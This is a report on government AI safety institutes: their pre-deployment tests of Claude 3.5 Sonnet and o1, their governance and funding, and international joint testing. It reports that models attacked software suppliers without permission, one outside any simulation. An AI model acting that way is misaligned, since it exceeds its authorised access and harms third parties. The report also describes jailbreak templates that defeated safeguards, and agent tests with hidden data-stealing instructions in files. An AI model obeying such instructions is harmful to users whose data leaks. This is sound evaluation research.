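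In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critic suspected that the evaluators' access had been shallow. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, and the critic thought the company would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the worry was reasonable because users have far more time with a model than an evaluator does.

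In its "early lessons" of October, the AI Security Institute considered easing the time pressure by doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company planned to release. But nobody knew how similar the two had to be. The institute also doubted whether it was safe to use quick tests to decide when to run slow ones. If an automated test wrongly suggests that a model is weak, the evaluator may never run the deeper test that would correct the mistake.

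A single test before launch also misses later changes. UK AISI wanted to test again when a developer added a tool such as web search, or when outside researchers found a better way to build agents. It hoped eventually to decide in advance which scores would cross a danger threshold. It had only begun that work in October 2024, so the two reports that followed contain no pass mark.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

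Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. On 19 November, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their test results for the model, the first they had issued together, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They had tested a pre-release version during "a limited period of access", but did not say how long it lasted. They compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

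NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the upgraded model solved 90% of the non-expert tasks in UK AISI's hacking tests, against 82% for the old model. It solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%), one more than the old model (29%). On Cybench, it solved 13 of 40 tasks, one fewer than the best comparison model.

UK AISI also checked how much human help the model needed on tasks it had failed. In one task, a tester told it how to exploit a weakness in a website and gave it the outline of a program, but it still could not write a working one. In a harder task, it regularly found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, even with hints. These sessions gave better evidence of the model's limits than its failures in automated tests did, because the testers had removed some of the obstacles.

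US AISI tested the model's biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model did significantly worse than human experts at designing DNA-cloning procedures, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well as them at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when US AISI gave it a programming environment with biology software. Without those tools, which any competent user could have supplied, the test would not have shown this ability.

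The software results were harder to interpret. TIME reported that the model was better than any other the institutes had tested at software engineering that might speed up AI research. It came first on UK AISI's software tasks, but only by 66% to 64%. US AISI scored its machine-learning tasks on a scale where 0% meant no improvement on the starting point and 100% matched the best human result. The model averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%, but US AISI found no statistically significant difference between them.

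The safeguard results were much clearer. UK AISI tested the new model with an attack it had tuned on the old one. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful questions, the new model complied 78% of the time on a single attempt and answered 98% of the questions at least once in five attempts. The old model had complied 99% of the time on a single attempt, so the new one resisted this attack somewhat better. But UK AISI had not adapted the attack to the new model, as a determined attacker could. The attack barely reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

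When UK AISI used another simple template on agents carrying out malicious tasks with simulated tools, a score for how well the agents did the harmful work rose from 6% to 71%. US AISI used variants of publicly available attacks and likewise got the model to comply with most of the harmful requests in every category it tested.

The institutes warned that their findings were preliminary and covered a narrow set of risks, and they cautioned against using them to judge whether the model was safe or fit for release. They said users would probably find better ways to improve its performance and get around its safeguards. The institutes had also tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models to avoid underestimating the new model, which may have made the OpenAI models look weaker than they were.

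### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. OpenAI's accompanying report mentioned the government tests but not their findings. The joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again described a limited period of access. UK AISI wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of the model's abilities.

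The institutes received an early version of o1 without all of the protections planned for the public release, and they published no safeguard results. This version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then reran the full set of tests. They compared o1 with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the three models used for comparison in the previous exercise.

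| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November) | Best comparison model | o1 (December) | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking tasks (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
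| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking scores are Pass@10. The o1 report's introduction gives the model's apprentice score as 46%, but this appears to be a misprint, since the detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%.

In most areas o1 did no better than the models already available. Difficulty using tools may have held it back. On one set of tasks, where some tools contain bugs that the agent has to notice, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many tests, and they made no claims about any other version. This was a serious limitation for a pre-deployment test, because the public was going to use a different version.

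In biology, o1 appeared weaker than human experts on four of the five LAB-Bench question sets and similar to them on reading tables. But on DNA cloning, o1 matched the experts when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests the multiple-choice format had been helping the models. Some of the new failures were very close to the correct answer, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379.

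Retesting the Claude model was a useful check on the tests. Between the two reports, its Cybench score rose from 13 tasks to 14, and its apprentice hacking score rose from 36% to 46%. Its machine-learning average fell from 57% to 49% after US AISI changed the time limits and the number of attempts. That eight-point drop is almost as large as the lead the institutes had reported in November over the best comparison model.

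### Is 18 out of 40 better than 14?

The most striking result for o1 was on Cybench, where it solved 18 of 40 tasks and the best comparison models solved 14. Forty tasks are a small sample of all the hacking challenges that someone could have set, and a different forty would have produced different scores. A confidence interval gives a range for the success rate that a model would have on a very large number of similar tasks. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is:

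(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

o1 solved 18 of 40 tasks, so the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 30.7% to 60.2%. For a model that solved 14 of the 40, the interval runs from 22.1% to 50.5%, which overlaps a great deal with o1's.

There can be a real difference between two scores even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the gap directly. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 40 tasks, the gap of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of about 11 points. Two equally capable models would differ by at least 10 points about 36% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that o1 was better.

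Both models attempted the same 40 tasks, which allows a stronger test. Some Cybench tasks took the fastest human team two minutes, and others took many hours. Comparing the models on the same tasks largely cancels out the noise that this spread in difficulty would otherwise add.

The comparison task by task is simple because o1 solved everything that any other model solved. Against a model that solved 14:

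- both models solved 14 tasks
- neither solved 22
- only o1 solved 4
- only the other model solved none

The 36 tasks on which the models agree do not help to separate them. If the models were equally capable, each of the remaining four would be a coin toss, and all four would favour o1 one time in 16. Counting an equally one-sided result in the other direction doubles this to 12.5%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Its result is much stronger evidence of a difference than the 36% from the comparison of totals, but it still falls short of the usual 5% standard, which a split of six to nil would have met.

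The totals also don't show how reliably o1 solved each task. Of the 18 tasks it solved, two were solved only once in ten attempts. If its real chance of solving such a task was one in ten per attempt, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so a second run could easily have ended with a total of 17 or 16. The UK AI Safety Institute later released optstop, a tool that addresses this kind of problem by testing more where uncertainty is high and stopping once the estimate is precise enough.

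On one cryptography task, though, o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and no other model succeeded once, a difference that luck is unlikely to explain. It also solved two other cryptography tasks that no comparison model solved, though less reliably. NIST cautiously described o1 as largely on par with the other models except for some additional ability in cryptography. The task-by-task results support that description better than they support a general claim that o1 was ten points better at hacking.

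## How the institutes are set up: mandate, money, access and independence

The UK and US institutes that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 were both set up without legislation. British ministers turned their taskforce into a permanent institute in November 2023, and the US Commerce Department announced an institute inside NIST the same month. Each government can therefore rename, move or restrict its institute without asking the legislature, and both have changed theirs considerably since 2025.

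### The new names

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the change from "safety" to "security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the government said in a statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

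Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, which is largely true of the 2024 tests, though the institute had also studied effects on people and society. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, feared that the government was turning away from safety in favour of national security. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported both comments. AI Now, an American research group, objected to the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that military use of frontier models carries its own security risks.

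The institute's later work suggests a smaller change than the critics feared. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists studies of chatbots and voters (September 2025), AI persuasion (December 2025) and models that flatter their users (April 2026), but bias and discrimination do not appear in the post titles. The institute also remained interested in models that might escape human control. Ten days after the renaming, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

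The American change followed in June 2025, when the administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had first considered "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), but the final name dropped "safety". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a few days earlier Lutnick described a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it."

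Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

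Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That is a fair description of the testing, but CAISI now had to assess American companies' models while also defending those companies' interests overseas. The word "demonstrable" may also matter, because loss of control is much harder to demonstrate in advance than a successful hack. The British government named loss of control as a risk when it renamed its institute, but the American remit does not mention it.

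CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The name follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which introduced "Super Intelligence" as the government's term for AI. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, describes NASA making the same change to its own vocabulary. NIST has given no exact date for the centre's change, but its general page on AI had the new title by 30 September, and the Associated Press was using the centre's new name by 8 November. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 remit almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

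### Money and the chain of command

UK AISI has far more money. DSIT, the British technology department, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1 billion worth of computing.

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, adds a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. It estimates that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, implies that UK AISI has eight times as much money. Both funding ratios are about right. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about six times $15 million, and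 £60 million is about eight times $10 million.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was appointed in April 2026 and left after four days. The White House forced Burns out after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. A department official said Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

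Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had by then asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politics might bias the centre's findings, or that the White House might tone them down to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The UK institute, like its counterpart in Washington, is close to the head of government. UK AISI once belonged to the technology department, but the government now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Ollie Ilott, the institute's director in 2024, was chosen in August 2026 to lead a new AI Taskforce (separate from the 2023 taskforce) at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*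 (2026). Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

UK AISI has changed directors more than once. Adam Beaumont held the post in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell shared it by November 2026. Transformer describes the institute's government links as a source of influence, which they probably are. But they would also make it easy for a prime minister who disliked the institute's findings to stop them. The institute's main protection at present is that no prime minister has wanted to do this.

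### Other countries' institutes

Other governments have mostly set up smaller bodies, often inside an existing research organisation. The table's figures for bodies outside Britain and the United States date from each body's launch or from 2025.

| Body | Legal basis | Parent body | Budget and staff | Tests models itself? | Can compel access? | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision | Cabinet Office | £60m a year; over 100 technical staff | Yes | No | Yes, except sensitive results |
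| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department decision | NIST | About $15m in 2026; under a third of UK AISI's staff | Yes | No | Guidance and reports on Chinese models |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the EU AI Act | European Commission | Over 125 staff | It can, or it can appoint experts | Yes | Guidance and codes of practice |
| Japan | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30 staff | Some, mainly in joint exercises | No | Testing guides |
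| Singapore | Government designation | Nanyang Technological University | S$50m for its host centre | Yes, partly in joint exercises | No | Joint test reports and research |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned | Yes | No | Research |
| Canada | Government decision | Federal innovation department | C$50m over five years | Some; also funds outside research | No | Research |
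| France | Government decision; no new legal entity | Defence secretariat and economy ministry | Staff of member bodies | Through its members | No | Research by members |
| India | Government decision | Electronics and IT ministry | Partner universities and institutes | Mainly through partners | No | Research by partners |
| Australia | Government decision | Federal industry department | A$29.9m | Yes, as planned | No | Plans to share research |
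| China (AI Safety and Development Association) | Association of institutions | None; state-linked members | Staff of member bodies | Through its members | No | Research by members |

Germany set up an institute in 2026 and in June issued a joint statement with Britain on ensuring that developers build advanced AI safely. A month earlier, UK AISI had agreed to share research and evaluation methods with its Australian counterpart. Such agreements let a small institute learn from a larger one, but do not by themselves give it access to models for testing.

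The EU AI Office is the only body here that can demand access to a model, under powers in the EU AI Act. South Korea's institute has a statutory basis, which makes it harder to abolish but does not require developers to give it access to their models.

### What developers hand over

On 2 April 2024, UK AISI announced a memorandum with its American counterpart. The two agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet that spring and shared its results with the US institute under the agreement.

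In August 2024 the American institute reached its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release. The joint reports on Claude and o1 followed within months. After the change of administration, CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new government's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of what CAISI gets from developers:

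- access to models before release, and further testing afterwards
- frequently, versions with reduced or removed safeguards
- the option of testing in classified settings
- participation by evaluators from other parts of government

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The British officials who negotiated with companies in 2023 would have been pleased with these terms, which developers had accepted without being legally required to.

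The other evaluators come through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group for testing AI's risks to national security. Its founding members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A company that gives CAISI a model may therefore also be showing it to people from the intelligence agencies. Their involvement improves the tests, because they know what real attackers are trying to do, but it may also make a cautious company think harder about what it hands over.

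NIST's announcement leaves out how long evaluators get with a model, whether a company can object to a finding, and what happens if it withdraws. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported. An official e-mail copy of the announcement survives.

UK AISI's partnerships are less uniform. In September 2025 it described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to make models more secure. That December it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A partnership with Microsoft, announced on the same day as CAISI's, covers testing for dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

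In February 2025, the British government announced its institute's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. The agreement is not improper, but a government that hopes a company will help its economy has a reason to judge that company's models leniently, and the institute that tests those models is part of the same government.

### Who decides what the public sees

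UK AISI now publishes much more than it did in May 2024, when it identified five models only by colour. In spring 2026 it published named assessments of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers also disclose some of its findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISI.

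In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out a new order, Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Under the order, the NSA director decides when to share certain assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers.

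CAISI still publishes some of its work, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the centre's updates includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the June instruction: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the last of which it tested with UK AISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes draft guidance on measuring uplift that CAISI released for public comment on 24 November.

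Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had asked it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary to explain this and the loss of two directors.

Reports on American models were already scarce before the pause. NIST lists none comparable to the o1 report after December 2024, although CAISI completed dozens of evaluations. CAISI could download the Chinese models on the list without permission because their weights were openly available. Its most public work is therefore the work that requires the least cooperation from companies.

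The pause drew objections from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help outside researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a system could help an attacker, which is a good reason to withhold those details but not obviously a reason to withhold a whole assessment. UK AISI has published assessments of the same kind of risk.

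### Should the evaluator also regulate?

The main argument for keeping testing separate from regulation is that a company will more readily show its weakest safeguards to people who cannot fine it or stop a launch. An evaluator without legal duties can also change its tests quickly, and researchers from AI companies may prefer running experiments to enforcing rules.

The institutes' access to models has improved. In early 2024, three of four major developers had reportedly not given UK AISI pre-release access. By May 2026, five developers had testing agreements with CAISI and were often supplying versions without safeguards. OpenAI also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But access still depends on developers' willingness, and Meta and Amazon, which both took part in the Bletchley testing session, are not among the five.

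Hiring from the companies has worked too, at least in Britain. The senior researchers at UK AISI include former leaders of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. But if past work for a company the president dislikes disqualifies candidates, as the Burns affair suggests it may, CAISI will find it hard to recruit from the small group of people who know how to test these models. Hiring from the companies also means that evaluators may have friends, and perhaps future jobs, at the companies they are testing.

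UK AISI has openly criticised companies whose cooperation it needs, although critics argue that an evaluator who depends on a company's permission cannot press it very hard or report freely. In September 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A month later, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a similar attack outside any simulation. The second case is weaker evidence that the institute can report freely, because the attack happened during its own testing and involved real people, so it could hardly have kept quiet. Outsiders also cannot know what UK AISI found and chose not to publish.

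The critics have a stronger case about influence. As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at an AI company is legally required to listen to CAISI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested the model only days before, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders whom the president listens to had more influence.

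This episode also weakens the case for separation as the United States practises it. CAISI has no regulatory power, but its parent department does, and the department used that power against a company that had given CAISI access. A developer deciding how much to reveal to CAISI must consider what the whole department might do. So American companies now face some of the risks of dealing with a regulator, without the published rules and rights of appeal that usually come with one.

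In both arguments, the companies are the main threat to an evaluator's independence. But the clearest interference with CAISI has come from its own government, which removed a director and paused its reports. The power to fine companies would not have prevented either action, though a statute specifying CAISI's duties, including what it must publish, might have made both harder.

Congress has considered part of that remedy in the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers would prefer to put CAISI in a different department because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, said oversight should sit "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than inside the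 national security apparatus (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Britain has had a milder version of the same debate. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Ministers have yet to introduce the AI bill they once promised. The EU AI Office, which combines both roles, may provide the best test of the candour argument. But its enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies show a regulator less than UK AISI.

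## From Paris to New Delhi: the later summits and the network of institutes

The Bletchley and Seoul summits focused on the dangers of frontier models. The next two, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, were mainly about investment, access and economic development. The institutes kept testing models together through an international network that meets between summits.

### Paris, February 2025

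France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories wanted wider access to AI, a less concentrated market and lower energy use. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety and took note of the companies' voluntary commitments, but added nothing on testing. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for common risk thresholds by then, but the statement contains none. The frontier safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were also due at the Paris summit.

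Money got more attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

ThePrint reported that fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union, but the United States and Britain refused. They had nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

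### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit, and this time the United States and Britain endorsed the declaration, as did China and the EU, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The number of endorsing countries and organisations seems to have grown after the summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 on 21 February, MLex gives 89 two days later, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

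The emphasis of the summit declarations has changed since 2023. At Bletchley, governments accepted that frontier AI had the potential for "catastrophic" harm. In the New Delhi preamble, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". They organised the declaration around seven themes, beginning with human capital and access for social empowerment and including trustworthy AI. They described the declaration as voluntary and non-binding, which probably made it easier for such different governments to endorse.

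In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies made two new promises. They will share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, as evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, and they will strengthen evaluations in different languages and cultural settings. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods.

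Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities or gives a government access to a model before release. The summit's headline figure was again financial, a $200 billion investment boost according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva.

### Who welcomed the change, and who didn't

Supporters thought the earlier summits had been too narrow. The Week credited India with broadening the focus to uses of AI that could drive growth and social inclusion, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, liked the declaration's emphasis on transparency and real-world usage data. Its *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes that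 data as a way for governments and communities to check how AI affects them.

This side also has a good practical argument. Very few countries have a company that builds frontier models, so a summit about testing those models gives most governments little to do.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He expected extremely capable systems within a few years and wanted governments to treat the security risks with much more urgency. Britain gave a similar reason for not signing. On this view, the danger is that the summits turned to other subjects just as models were becoming capable enough for the tests to matter.

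The multilingual promise is harder to place on either side. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed it in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* as the first of its kind, but noted that it is not binding. The promise is mostly about whether AI works well in more languages. But the institutes' own tests had already shown that a safeguard that holds in English can fail in Korean, so a company that took the promise seriously would probably also find safety problems.

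### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and independent experts write it with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and the first full report in January 2025, before Paris. Two short updates followed in autumn 2025, and the second full report came out in February 2026, before New Delhi.

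The report draws on published research, including the institutes' evaluations, and weighs it against other evidence. It includes no new tests of models. It gives ministers who do not read technical test reports some idea of what the tests have found, but readers cannot check it against results that an institute keeps secret. UK AISI provides the secretariat, so it helps produce both the report and some of the evidence in it.

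The UN now has its own version, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, which warns that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

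The panel presented the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN members. The Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The turn at Paris and New Delhi may therefore reflect what most governments want, not only what the two hosts preferred. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

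### The Network

The joint testing happens outside the summits, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Institutes and government offices from ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the institutes and offices as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

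The network also soon dropped the word "safety" from its name. When directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, someone proposed a new name to match the British and American rebranding, but some members objected, the head of the South Korean institute said in an interview (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Members had dropped their objections by December. The British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that, after a meeting in San Diego, the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its new coordinator. The United States had led the network until then.

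### Three institutes test the same model

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public questions. They chose easy, widely used tests because they wanted to learn about testing itself. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results.

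| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The maths scores initially differed by 6.5 points, even though Singapore and the United States had given the model the same worked examples. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After Singapore corrected its result, the gap almost disappeared.

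The American and British scores on the reading test did not converge, because there was no mistake to fix. The test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answer that is right) and recall (the share of the right answer that the model gives). The Americans had worked harder on their prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the British.

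That gap came from writing a different prompt, and it is more than twenty times as large as the margins of error, which are under half a point. The margins can't have included the effect of the prompt, and a reader who saw only the British score would have had no way of knowing this.

### Ten languages

In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. People who knew each language then judged the answers.

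*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did a little worse in other languages than in English, though scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. They were weakest at handling attempts to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

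The institutes also had a third model grade the answers. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most often because it graded an answer as safe based on an opening warning, even though the answer then gave the harmful information. An evaluator who relied on automatic grading would therefore have overrated some of the safeguards.

### The agent exercise of July 2025

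Nine members took part in the third exercise, which was the largest and the first on agents. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the third used American software for one of its hacking tests.

Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This half had 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes tested two unnamed models as agents, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B). They gave the agents simulated tools, so no real money or data could move. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file or web page that contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third kind was innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a list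 of tweets when one of them contained a password.

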